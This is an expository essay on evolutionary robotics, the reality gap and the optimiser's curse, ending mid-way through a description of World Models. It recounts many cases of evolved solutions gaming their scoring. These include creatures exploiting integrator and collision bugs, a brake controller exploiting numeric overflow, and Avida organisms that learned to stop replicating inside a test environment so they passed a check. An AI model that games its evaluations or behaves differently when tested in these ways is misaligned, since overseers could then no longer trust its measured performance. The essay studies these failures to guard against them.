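# Simulators matched to real hardware: the argument from evolutionary computation

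## Evolving designs in simulation, and the argument for matching the hardware

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods based on natural selection. An evolutionary algorithm gives each candidate solution in a population a score, called its fitness, then keeps the better candidates and varies them to make the next population. In evolutionary robotics the candidates are usually controllers, which are programs or neural networks that turn a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. (Researchers in the related field of reinforcement learning call a controller a policy.) Researchers mostly score the candidates in a simulator and then run the winner on a physical robot, a step known as transfer. The winner often performs far worse on the robot than in the simulator, and some practitioners have concluded that a simulator used for search should match the hardware.

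### An evolutionary algorithm, step by step

Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, worked with a robot simple enough to follow in full. It has four legs with two motors each, and every motor swings back and forth in a sine wave:

$$\alpha(i,t) = \frac{5\pi}{12}\, dir(i)\, p_1 - \frac{5\pi}{12}\, p_2 \sin(2\pi t - \phi(i))$$

Here α is the angle the controller commands for motor *i* at time *t*. The parameter *p*₁ sets how far the centre of the swing is from the neutral position, and *p*₂ sets how wide the swing is. Both lie between 0 and 1. The term *dir(i)* is 1 for the front-right and rear-left legs and −1 for the other two, while φ(*i*) puts the lower motor of each leg a quarter of a cycle behind the upper one. These two parameters define a whole gait, and its fitness is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds.

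The survey article *Evolutionary robotics* sets out the standard loop, which for this robot goes as follows:

1. Draw a population of random pairs (*p*₁, *p*₂). These codes are the genotypes.
2. Score each pair: build the controller from the two numbers, put the robot at the start, let it move for ten seconds and measure the distance.
3. Select parents, favouring the pairs that went further.
4. Make new pairs from the parents, by small random changes (mutation) and by mixing two parents (crossover).
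5. Go back to step 2 with the new pairs, and stop when the budget of tests runs out or a gait is good enough.

This loop receives one number for each candidate and uses no information about legs or floors. The rest of the procedure is the same whether someone measured that number with a tape measure or a program computed it.

### Why the scoring happens in a simulator

Evolving even two parameters can take thousands of walks. In one set of runs, Mouret and colleagues used 40 candidates over 200 generations, or about 8,000 walks. A real robot would need some 22 hours of walking to do them all, not counting the trips back to the starting line. Bigger problems need far more. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, put a typical run at hundreds of thousands of fitness tests, and Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, speak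 of millions.

Jakobi cites an experiment in which Floreano and Mondada evolved collision-free navigation on a real Khepera, a two-wheeled research robot less than six centimetres across. It took 100 generations at 39 minutes each, or 65 hours, to evolve a fairly modest behaviour. Jakobi also notes that something has to return the robot to its starting position without human help, batteries run down, a power cable is not always possible, and machines break under constant random battering. Sofge, Potter and colleagues (2007), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics*, add that a bad controller can damage the robot or injure bystanders, especially early in the run. Hardware also wears, as *Evolved embodied phase coordination enables robust quadruped robot locomotion* (2019) points out, so the robot changes slightly between the first generation and the last.

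In a simulator, a fall does no damage, and the same test can be repeated under identical conditions. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) report in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that current simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. So the usual practice, according to Lehman (2019) in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, is to evolve in simulation first, transfer the result to a physical robot, and perhaps continue evolving it there.

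### What a physics simulator computes

A physics simulator holds a list of numbers that describes the robot and its surroundings at one instant: the position, orientation and velocity of every part. It advances this list by a small time step, over and over. One pass goes roughly like this:

1. A sensor model works out what each sensor would read in the current state, and the controller turns the readings into commands. (The quadruped above skips the readings, since its commands depend only on the clock.)
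2. A motor model converts the commands into forces or torques at the joints.
3. A collision routine finds which parts touch the floor or each other, and a contact model assigns the forces between them, including friction.
4. A numerical integrator takes the resulting accelerations and computes the velocities and positions one time step later.

The simplest integrator is Euler's method. With position *x*, velocity *v*, acceleration *a* and time step Δt, it sets

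$$v(t+\Delta t) = v(t) + a(t)\,\Delta t, \qquad x(t+\Delta t) = x(t) + v(t)\,\Delta t$$

This treats velocity and acceleration as constant within the step, which is a poor assumption when a foot strikes the ground. Shorter steps or more elaborate integrators reduce the error but take more computing time. With one-millisecond steps, a ten-second walk takes 10,000 passes, and the 8,000 walks above take 80 million.

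That arithmetic is why simulators used for search simplify the physics. Most robot simulators treat every part as perfectly rigid. *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning* (2020) notes that this is reasonable for a large proportion of robots, though motors are harder to reproduce. *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* (2018) reports that physics engines from the games industry often give up some accuracy for stability. However, Jakobi reports an argument by Matarić and Cliff that, as robots and their tasks get more complicated, a carefully validated simulator would become so slow and so laborious to build that evolving on the real robot would be just as quick.

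A simulator can also be quite small. In 1995 Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, built one for the Khepera that updates only once every 100 simulated milliseconds. At each update it changes the speed of each wheel by

$$\Delta v_t = K_p P_t + K_i I_t + K_d D_t$$

where *P* is proportional to the current error in speed, *I* sums the errors of the last five updates and *D* depends on the previous change. The three constants (3800, 800 and 100) are the ones in the robot's own motor controller. For each infrared proximity sensor the simulator traces ten rays across a half-circle and adds up their contributions:

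$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \cos\phi_i \left(\frac{a}{d_i^2} + b\right)$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the distance to the nearest object along ray *i*, φᵢ is the angle at which the ray leaves the sensor, and *a* and *b* are constants that the three researchers fitted to readings from the real robot. They left out the height of objects, which they judged unimportant. They say they chose the level of detail intuitively.

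### Where simulator and hardware differ

The difference between the simulated and the physical system is the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues object to treating it as a single thing, and break it into many smaller gaps in dynamics, perception, actuation and the design of the whole system. The main ones are these:

| Part of the system | Usual simplification | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Rigid links and ideal joints | Links bend and vibrate, joints have friction and play |
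| Contact | A few contact points and a simple friction law | Materials deform; surfaces stick, slip and separate |
| Parameters | Fixed values for mass, inertia and friction | Values are hard to measure and change with wear and temperature |
| Time | Discrete steps | Continuous motion, from which the computed motion slowly drifts |
| Battery | Constant supply | Voltage drops under load, and the available torque with it |
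| Motors | Immediate torque in proportion to the command | Lag, dead zones and filters hidden in the firmware |
| Sensors | Clean readings plus simple random noise | Noise that depends on distance, surface, motion and temperature |
| Communication and safety | Instant messages and no safety stops | Delays, lost data and protective shutdowns |

How much each row matters depends on the robot. Mouret and colleagues mostly blamed contact for the mismatch in their quadruped, because the simulator could not reproduce slipping feet accurately. They also found fast, unstable gaits harder to simulate than slow, steady ones, since an unstable system magnifies small errors. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a mismatch in the motors can be the main source of error even when the models of body and sensors are perfect. Some phenomena, such as turbulent air, are so sensitive to their starting conditions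 that even a perfect model would not reproduce a particular run.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

Much of the older literature uses "reality gap" for the drop in a robot's score after transfer. Aljalbout and colleagues separate the two ideas. For them the reality gap is a property of the simulator and the real system, with two main components:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\left[D\left(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

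$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{real}}\left[D\left(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right]$$

*T*(· | *s*, *a*) is the probability distribution over the next state after the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, and *O*(· | *s*) is the distribution over sensor readings in state *s*. *D* is any measure of how much two distributions differ. The formula takes situations from the real system and averages how much the simulator's predictions for them differ from what really happens.

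The performance gap belongs to one particular controller, π. Let *J*(π) be its expected score, which for the walking robot is the distance covered. (Aljalbout and colleagues define it as a sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less.) Then

$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

The performance gap can be small while the reality gap is large. Suppose the simulator's floor friction is badly wrong. A gait that sets its feet down firmly may cover almost the same distance in both worlds, while one that slides along on its feet does not. This is why Aljalbout and colleagues say that successful transfer does not require an exact replica of the real dynamics, which they consider unattainable anyway. Jakobi compares such transfer to firing a shotgun at a barn door from five paces, where an aim that is off by a metre still hits. Controllers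 that correct themselves using sensor feedback tolerate more simulator error than those that don't. Conversely, for an unstable gait, a small error in the simulator may be enough to turn a walk into a fall.

Under the second formula, a robot that stands still both in simulation and in reality has a performance gap of zero. A small gap is therefore no use without a good score on the hardware. Jakobi counts a transfer as successful only if the controller reliably does its task in reality, whatever it did in the simulator.

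### Brooks's warning, and the argument

In *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, Brooks (1991) discussed the difficulty of moving programs evolved in simulation to a real robot. He thought it nearly certain that "programs which work well on simulated robots will completely fail on real robots", because real sensing and actuation differ from the simulated kind and real-world dynamics are very hard to simulate. Sensors, he wrote, give at best a fuzzy approximation of what they seem to measure, and often return something else entirely. Jakobi and colleagues, who quote the passage, suspected that he was thinking of less tractable robots than the Khepera, which they thought far easier to simulate than many others.

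Brooks's warning would hold for a program that somebody wrote by hand. Evolutionary search adds a further worry. Most engineers, as Mouret and colleagues remark, have an intuitive sense of what their simulation tools get wrong, and avoid relying on it. An evolutionary algorithm works from the score alone, so a gait that gains distance from a modelling error ranks exactly as high as one that gains the same distance honestly. The argument for matching the simulator to the hardware then runs:

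1. Every simulator differs from the hardware it stands for.
2. A strong search finds the differences that raise fitness.
3. Solutions that rest on those differences fail on the hardware.
4. Matching the simulator to the hardware removes the differences that pay.

Therefore, anyone who uses a simulator for search should match it to the hardware.

For premise 1, Jakobi argues that a simulation can include only a finite set of real-world features and models even those inaccurately. For premise 2, Mouret and colleagues argue that nothing stops an optimisation algorithm from exploiting a badly modelled effect if it improves the score. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis report that simulated robots commonly "explode", breaking their own joints, because this flings the body along at high speed.

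Premise 3 is a little stronger than what Jakobi wrote, which was that a controller that depends on features with no counterpart in reality will "more likely than not" fail. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that such a controller may also endanger the robot and the people near it.

The clearest statement of the reasoning behind premise 4 is Jakobi's account of the conventional approach, which he goes on to reject. Followers of this approach try to model, as accurately as possible, everything that could conceivably affect the robot's behaviour. If they succeed, they can let evolution proceed unrestricted, because whatever the controllers come to depend on will also exist in the real world. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis doubt that any simulator will ever be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to make transfer easy, but they still list accuracy as a requirement, arguing that more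 of it reduces the reality gap.

"Matching" can mean raising the simulator's fidelity, which is how closely and in how much detail it reproduces the physical system, for instance by adding a battery model. It can also mean calibration, which is setting the simulator's parameters from measurements of the hardware, as with the constants in the Khepera's infrared model. In either sense, premise 4 requires removing only the differences that evolution can exploit, not making the perfect copy that premise 1 rules out. Nobody knows which differences those are before the search begins, so the conventional approach tries to model everything.

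## What counts as exploiting a simulator

Researchers usually discover simulator errors that raise scores only after a search has exploited one. A strange high-scoring solution may rely on such an error, but it may also be a good solution that nobody expected, or the fitness function may have rewarded something nobody wanted. To check whether the simulator is at fault, researchers can correct the part of the model that the solution relies on and score the solution again with the same fitness function. If the high score disappears, the solution was exploiting the simulator.

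In symbols, let *M*(*x*) be the behaviour that the simulator *M* computes for candidate *x*, and let *F* be the fitness function, which turns behaviour into a number. *M′* is the same simulator with the suspected error repaired. A high-scoring candidate exploits the simulator if

$$F(M(x)) \gg F(M'(x))$$

The test has to use the same candidate in both simulators, because a new search in the repaired one, *M′*, would usually find something else that scores well. A small drop in score proves little, since a gait tuned to one value of floor friction will probably lose some distance under any other. *M′* only needs to be right about the suspected error, so the test doesn't require the hardware. By contrast, the performance gap between simulator and hardware combines the effects of every error.

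If the score survives the repair and the designer still doesn't want the result, the fitness function is misspecified.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects many of the cases that people cite. It contains 32 stories, chosen from 90 responses to a call for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, and covers the work of more than 50 researchers. The paper sorts the stories into four rough groups: misspecified fitness functions, "unintended debugging" (evolution exposes a bug in a simulation or in hardware), solutions that exceeded expectations, and convergence with biology. The test moves a few stories out of their original groups.

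### Scores that depend on an error

In work from 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with body and controller evolving together. His simulator at first used Euler's method, which was good enough for ordinary motion but accumulated errors when motion was fast. Some swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the resulting errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

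A single block on a frictionless spring shows where the extra energy comes from. Its acceleration is −ω²*x*, where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second, and in reality its energy *E* never changes. Putting that acceleration into the Euler formulas gives, after each step,

$$E(t+\Delta t) = (1 + \omega^2 \Delta t^2)\,E(t)$$

With time steps of a hundredth of a second, a block that swings once a second gains nearly 50% in energy each second. At five swings a second, its energy grows about 12,000-fold each second. Sims's creatures had joints and moved through resisting water, so their figures would differ, but the same effect explains why quick twitching helped them and slow paddling did not. A better integrator removes the energy gain while the fitness function still rewards speed, so this is a clear case of exploitation.

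Sims's jumping creatures relied on a fault in the code that detects and responds to collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Sims patched both faults, and according to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures then evolved many other ways of moving that broke no physical laws.

The soft robots in *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) are made of small cubes, some of which swell and shrink by 20% like muscles. A robot's fitness is how far its centre of mass moves in ten of these cycles. To save computing time, the simulator used a longer time step for robots with fewer cubes. Lehman and colleagues describe how the robots evolved to have only a few cubes, and so got a long time step. Their lowest cubes could then sink into the ground between steps before the collision routine detected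 it. The physics engine pushed them out again, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

Many contact models push an overlapping body back like a spring, with a force of *k* times the depth of overlap. A cube moving down at speed *v* can get as deep as *v*Δ*t* before the next check. The spring then releases

$$\tfrac{1}{2}k\,(v\,\Delta t)^2$$

and the cube did no work against the spring on the way in, so this energy is free. If the simulator worked like this, doubling the time step would have quadrupled the gift, which is a good reason to shed cubes. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, changed how the simulator calculated the step and raised the minimum size of a robot. The last of these doesn't correct the physics. It only keeps the search away from the robots for which the physics is worst.

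*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a purely numerical case. Robert Feldt evolved programs to control a brake that stops aircraft after they land and catch a cable. The aircraft weigh 4 to 25 tonnes and land at 30 to 100 metres per second. The program sets a new brake pressure for every ten metres of cable. It is penalised if the aircraft runs past 335 metres, if the force on the cable exceeds 360 kilonewtons, if the pilot feels more than 2.8 g, or if the load on the hook is more than the aircraft's structure can take. A perfect program has a total penalty of zero.

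When Feldt first ran the search, in 1997, nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs commanded forces so large that the computer could not store the number and sometimes recorded it as zero, which meant the simulation registered no strain on the aircraft. Feldt has also described the fault as programs producing "not a number", a special value for which the check "greater than the limit" is always false. With the arithmetic repaired, the same programs would tear the aircraft apart and score terribly. Such early success was suspicious, since the best of 80 evolved programs in Feldt's published results still failed 392 of 10,000 test landings.

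William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping for something like a new buckyball. The fitness function was the physicists' own well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms. The search returned all the atoms sitting on one and the same point. Lehman and colleagues don't give the formula, but a standard one for the energy of two atoms at distance *r*, the Buckingham potential, shows how this can happen:

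$$V(r) = A e^{-Br} - \frac{C}{r^6}$$

The formula works well at ordinary distances. As *r* approaches zero, the first term, which represents repulsion, levels off at *A*, while the second falls without limit. The lowest energy is therefore at zero distance, where real atoms would repel each other violently.

This case counts as exploiting a simulator if we distinguish the quantity the designer rewards from the code that computes it. Lehman and colleagues classify it as misspecified fitness, understandably, since the faulty model and the fitness function were the same piece of code. But the physicists did want low energy, and the model miscalculated it at distances for which presumably nobody had ever used it. If the calculation were corrected and low energy were still rewarded, the pile of atoms would score badly.

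### Scores that survive the correction

Sims tried to evolve creatures that walked, scoring each by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Evolution first produced tall, stiff bodies that fell over, some with a somersault to carry them further. A rigid tower of height *h* moves its centre sideways by about *h*/2 when it tips over, so taller towers score more. Real towers also move this way, so no repair to the physics would have helped. Sims instead let each creature settle before the scoring began.

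When Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jump, he twice got some that scored well without jumping, although nothing was wrong with the simulator. His first fitness function was the greatest height that the centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but sometimes it produced a tall tower that stood still. He then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some very tall creatures now scored almost ten times better than before. Each was a heavy head on a long thin pole, and as it fell head first, the foot of the pole swung up into the air.

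Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as two families of designs that an earlier paper had described as probably the best possible. One of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The system met every formal requirement because nobody had thought to set a maximum thickness, and nothing in the story suggests that the optics were wrong.

Other odd results are good solutions. Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could adapt to damage, so they searched in simulation for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touches the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't walk with all six feet off the ground the whole time, but the search found a gait in which it flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. The scoring ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the flip didn't count.

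In another experiment, a robot arm had to move a small box to as many places as possible with a gripper that could not open or close on command. Some of the evolved controllers swept the arm across the table and hit the box so that it forced the fingers open and became held between them. Lehman and colleagues classify this as unintended debugging, but they report no error in the physics, and if there was none, the score passes the test. However, if the real gripper's fingers lock harder than the simulated ones, the grip is an artefact of the simulator.

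They pair it with a story about a simulated arm, OSCAR-6, which does involve a bug. A change to the simulator had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, and evolution took five times as long. The controllers that finally worked turned the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole arm round. Evolution exposed a simulator error, but the error did not raise the score, since it only made the task harder.

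The elbow walk differs from the 20-metre lens in whether the designer is happy to keep the result after seeing it, and a better simulator can't determine that.

### Where the test is hard to apply

The test applies only if the simulator is meant to represent something else and can get it wrong. A team at the University of Freiburg used evolution to play the Atari game Q\*bert and found a sequence of moves after which the game stays on the same level and the score rises endlessly. This raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The bug is real, but the game was itself the target, so there is nothing else it should match.

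In a 1997 class tournament in five-in-a-row, played on a board without edges, one evolved player opened with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their boards to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, and so they really did forfeit. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit worked only with the quirks of one particular chip. In both cases, evolution exploited the real system rather than a simulation of it.

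Charles Ofria's experiment with digital organisms is harder to place. It ran in Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves with mutations and compete for computing time. They can earn faster reproduction by doing useful tasks: Discover (2005) describes how Christoph Adami rewarded organisms in this way for reading and adding numbers. Ofria wanted to study robustness to harmful mutations on its own, so he tried to stop the organisms from replicating any faster. As Lehman and colleagues describe it, his procedure was this:

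1. Pause the system whenever a mutation occurs.
2. Run the mutant alone in a separate test environment and measure how fast it replicates.
3. Delete the mutant if it is faster than its parent, and otherwise put it back.

Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to climb. Ofria eventually noticed that he was giving every organism in the test environment the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so faster mutants registered as not replicating, and the procedure put them back into the population.

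The test environment stood in for the main one much as a simulator stands in for a robot, but it used fixed inputs, which the main environment did not. Passing meant a low reading here instead of a high one. Ofria corrected the difference in inputs by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the main environment. This helped, so the first trick counts as exploiting the test environment.

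But replication rates kept rising. Some organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time, at random. One that did a task on half its runs had an even chance of looking slow when Ofria measured it, and if it got through, it could replicate faster afterwards. This second trick worked even though the inputs were now right, because the fault was in the rule, which let a mutant through after one lucky measurement. Ofria eventually tracked replication rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. The two tricks therefore fall on opposite sides of the line, although people usually tell them as one story.

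A similar doubt applies to an experiment in which neural networks were supposed to learn, within one lifetime, which foods were poisonous. Food and poison always alternated, and the successful networks ignored the items and reversed their last answer each time. Lehman and colleagues call this misspecified fitness. But the fix was to shuffle the order and leave the reward unchanged, so by the test the networks exploited a simulated world that was too regular. Whether the order of the items belongs to the world or to the scoring is partly a matter of choice, so the boundary seems unclear here.

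### How much the collection proves

The five clear cases come from four kinds of software, written by different people for different purposes: a simulator for rigid blocks, one for soft bodies, a model of a braking system and an energy formula for atoms. This is decent support for the second premise of the argument for matching, that a strong search finds the differences that raise fitness. At the very least, the problem isn't confined to one badly written program.

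The collection by Lehman and colleagues doesn't show how often evolution exploits a simulator. They asked for surprising stories and picked what they call the "greatest hits", and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd happened. The 90 submissions can't serve as a denominator because each was already a surprise, so the fraction chosen, 32 out of 90, reflects only how selective the editors were.

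The stories are first-hand, which is better than the hearsay they replaced, but some contributors were recalling events from twenty years earlier, and everyone whose story was selected became a co-author. Other sources give the stories some support. *Testing Darwin* (2005), published 13 years before the collection, describes Ofria's organisms "playing dead". On the web page for his video *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims mentions outtakes in which the creatures found unexpected methods of cheating. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which describes a re-implementation of Sims's work on off-the-shelf physics engines, aims to warn readers about the engines' deficiencies.

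Other biases would instead make a rate of exploits estimated from published papers too low. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers tend to leave such episodes out of their papers because surprise is subjective, the episodes have little to do with the research question, and convention favours reporting only the experiments that worked. Two of the clear cases were left out in this way. Cheney and colleagues don't mention robots sinking into the ground, and Feldt doesn't mention the overflow, though he does warn that the evaluation environment must be free from errors because every evolved program depends on it. Exploits are also easiest to catch when they look ridiculous, and one that adds 5% to the speed of an otherwise sensible gait might never be suspected.

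Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them. Such a survey would be useful, but it would also count surprises that don't exploit the simulator, such as robots that walk on their elbows. To measure how often evolution exploits simulators, someone would have to take the winners of many ordinary runs, rescore them in a corrected or more accurate simulator, and count how many do much worse.

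The clear cases also have little bearing on the third premise, that such solutions fail on the hardware. No one reports trying the solution on a physical system in any of the five cases. The researchers saw creatures shooting through the water or atoms piled on a point, and knew enough physics to reject the solutions without testing them.

### Exploits as a way to find bugs

Lehman and colleagues argue that evolution can be an efficient way to debug a simulator, because an exploit reveals a fault that would otherwise have stayed in it. They say the aircraft brake example inspired early ideas about using evolution to test software. In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) later proposed evolving programs at the start of a project to learn which inputs are difficult and what trade-offs the different requirements involve.

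This suggests that matching a simulator to hardware takes less work if researchers run the search, fix the errors it exploits and run it again, rather than modelling everything in advance. Sims did roughly this with his integrator and his collision code, and it worked. But someone has to notice the errors, and the score alone is a poor guide, as Krcah's tenfold improvement showed. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly and check that they are physically reasonable.

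There is also no guarantee that the repairs will end. Punch's physicists patched their model so that atoms could no longer share a point, then ran the search again. It found another solution with very low energy, but this one violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

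## Why search selects a simulator's errors, and what is lost on transfer

Sims's creatures exploited conspicuous bugs, but small, ordinary errors can also mislead a search. A simulator scores some candidates a little too high and others a little too low, and the top-scoring candidate is probably one it scored too high. A short calculation shows how large this effect is, and experiments with a video game, robot swarms and flapping wings show what happens to such candidates on transfer.

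### The winner's expected error

Let *f* be a candidate's true performance on the hardware and *e* the simulator's error for that candidate. The simulated score is then

$$s = f + e$$

The search draws *N* independent candidates and keeps the one with the highest *s*. Assume that *f* and *e* are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and that *f* has variance 1 and *e* has variance σ². Then σ is the typical size of the simulator's error relative to the typical difference between candidates. The simulator's errors average to zero over all candidates.

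The winner's expected performance and error follow in four steps:

1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1+σ²).
2. Let *m* be the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's expected score is *m*√(1+σ²).
3. For normal variables, a share 1/(1+σ²) of any given score is on average true performance, and the remaining share σ²/(1+σ²) is error.
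4. Multiplying the winner's score by these shares gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f_{\text{win}}] = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[e_{\text{win}}] = \frac{m\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

For 1,000 candidates, *m* is about 3.24, which gives these values:

| Typical error σ | Winner's simulated score | Winner's true performance | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
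| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The simulator's expected error for a randomly picked candidate is zero, but when its errors are as large as the real differences between candidates, half of the winner's score is error.

The drop in score on transfer is larger than the performance lost by choosing the wrong candidate. With σ = 0.5, the winner's score falls by 0.72 on the hardware, but its true performance is 0.34 below the 3.24 achieved by the candidate a perfect simulator would have selected. With σ = 1, the drop is 2.29 and the loss is 0.95. Someone who measures only the drop will therefore overestimate how much a better simulator would improve performance on the hardware.

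More search still helps in this model. With σ = 1, the winner's true performance rises from 1.09 for ten candidates to about 3.4 for a million. The error in its simulated score grows just as fast, so more search produces a better robot that falls further short of its score.

### The optimiser's curse and simulation optimisation bias

Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse, a name Smith and Winkler introduced in *The optimizer's curse* (2006). They studied people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. In one of their examples, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are truly worth zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, which is also the expected disappointment, even though each estimate is unbiased. In 2007 Smith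 and Winkler corrected some of the paper's simulated figures, but the disappointment still shrank as the true values moved further apart, because errors rarely decide the choice when one option is clearly better than the rest.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related result for robot controllers. Their search doesn't use one simulator but *n* versions of it, each with its own randomly drawn masses, friction coefficients and so on. Let *J*(θ, ξ) be the score of controller θ in the version with parameters ξ. The search maximises the average score over its *n* versions, which they write as *Ĵ*ₙ(θ). The simulation optimisation bias is

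$$b = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat{J}_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right] \;\geq\; 0$$

On average, the search's maximum is at least as high as the true optimum, which is the true score of the best controller over all possible versions. The search's maximum is at least as high as that controller's score in the *n* sampled versions, and that score equals its true score on average. Muratore and colleagues also prove that adding another version never raises the expected maximum.

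One example of the bias is a person in a catapult who doesn't know whether they are on Mars or Venus. The person can set only the spring's extension and wants the shot to be as low as possible on average. Gravity, the spring's stiffness and its starting extension all depend on the planet. With 30 randomly drawn planets, the best setting appeared to give a shot about 0.91 metres lower than any setting can really achieve on average.

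This bias is the difference between the winner's simulated score and the best true performance available, not the winner's own true performance. In the model of 1,000 candidates with σ = 0.5, it is 3.62 − 3.24 = 0.38, about half of the winner's error.

Muratore and colleagues introduce the bias as the optimiser exploiting modelling errors, but their proof covers only controllers that fit a finite sample of simulated robots too closely. It assumes that the real robot comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. If every simulated robot lacks the same physical effect, the bias still shrinks to zero as the sample size *n* grows, but the controller may fail on the real robot.

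### Rare bugs and large searches

Normally distributed errors have no extreme outliers, but bugs like the one in Sims's collision code produce them. Suppose that the simulator is perfect except for a bug that one candidate in 1,000 triggers, and that triggering it adds more to the score than any honest difference could. The chance that at least one of *N* independent candidates triggers it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^N$$

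Whenever that happens, the winner is a candidate that triggers the bug.

| Candidates tested | Chance of meeting the bug | Winner's true performance without the bug | With the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.24 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 3.85 | 1.50 |

About ten of the 10,000 candidates trigger the bug, and the search in effect picks the best of those ten and ignores the rest. The result is no better than testing only ten candidates. Ten trial runs would almost certainly not have revealed the bug, so a simulator that has worked well in small experiments may fail in a large search.

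The calculation treats candidates as independent, but in evolution each generation descends from the last, which can make exploits much easier to find. Suppose an exploit needs three features, each of which occurs in one candidate in 1,000. Independent draws would produce all three together once in a billion tries. But if each feature raises the score a little by itself, selection keeps each one as it appears, and a few thousand tests may be enough. The twitching swimmers fit this description, because a slightly faster twitch gave a creature slightly more free energy.

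On the other hand, related gaits are similar, so 8,000 gaits from a population that has settled on one way of walking amount to far fewer than 8,000 independent tries. Evolution may also fail to find an exploit that raises fitness only once it is complete. The percentages in the table are therefore only a rough guide to what an evolutionary run would encounter.

### When some candidates are harder to simulate

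The model also assumes that the simulator's errors are equally large for all candidates. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) reports a 2010 hypothesis by Koos and colleagues that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated phenomena. The model makes the same prediction if the errors are unequal.

Split the 1,000 candidates into two halves that are equally good in reality. In one half the typical error is 0.5, and in the other it is 2. For 500 candidates *m* is about 3.04, so the best of each half should look like this:

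| Half of the candidates | Best simulated score | True performance of that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Well simulated (σ = 0.5) | 3.40 | 2.72 |
| Badly simulated (σ = 2) | 6.79 | 1.36 |

The overall winner almost always comes from the badly simulated half, and in reality it is only half as good as the candidate it beats in simulation. This happens even though the simulator in this example has no bugs and is right on average in both halves. The quadruped of Mouret and colleagues has a similar split, because its fast gaits are harder to simulate than its slow ones.

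Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". In this model, the adjustment multiplies each score by 1/(1+σ²). If all errors are equally large, it lowers expectations but doesn't change the ranking, so the robot gets the same controller. In the split example, it multiplies the scores of the two halves by 0.8 and 0.2, turning 3.40 and 6.79 into 2.72 and 1.36, so the search selects the better candidate. The adjustment requires knowing how wrong the simulator is for each kind of candidate, which usually requires measurements on the hardware.

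Some of the loss on transfer comes from general inaccuracy in the simulator rather than from selection. If the simulated floor grips better than the real one, all gaits may lose distance, including those the search did not select. If they all lose the same amount, the ranking is still correct, and so is the search's choice. To separate this loss from the extra loss due to selection, researchers can take a behaviour that no search has optimised, run it in the simulator and on the real robot, and measure how much it loses.

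### An evolved controller inside a learned simulator

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) described an early case in which the simulator was itself a neural network. The target was a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across the room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and the task counts as solved at an average of 750 over 100 games.

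They built the simulator and the controller as follows:

1. Play 10,000 games with random actions and record them.
2. Train a network to compress each frame of video into 64 numbers.
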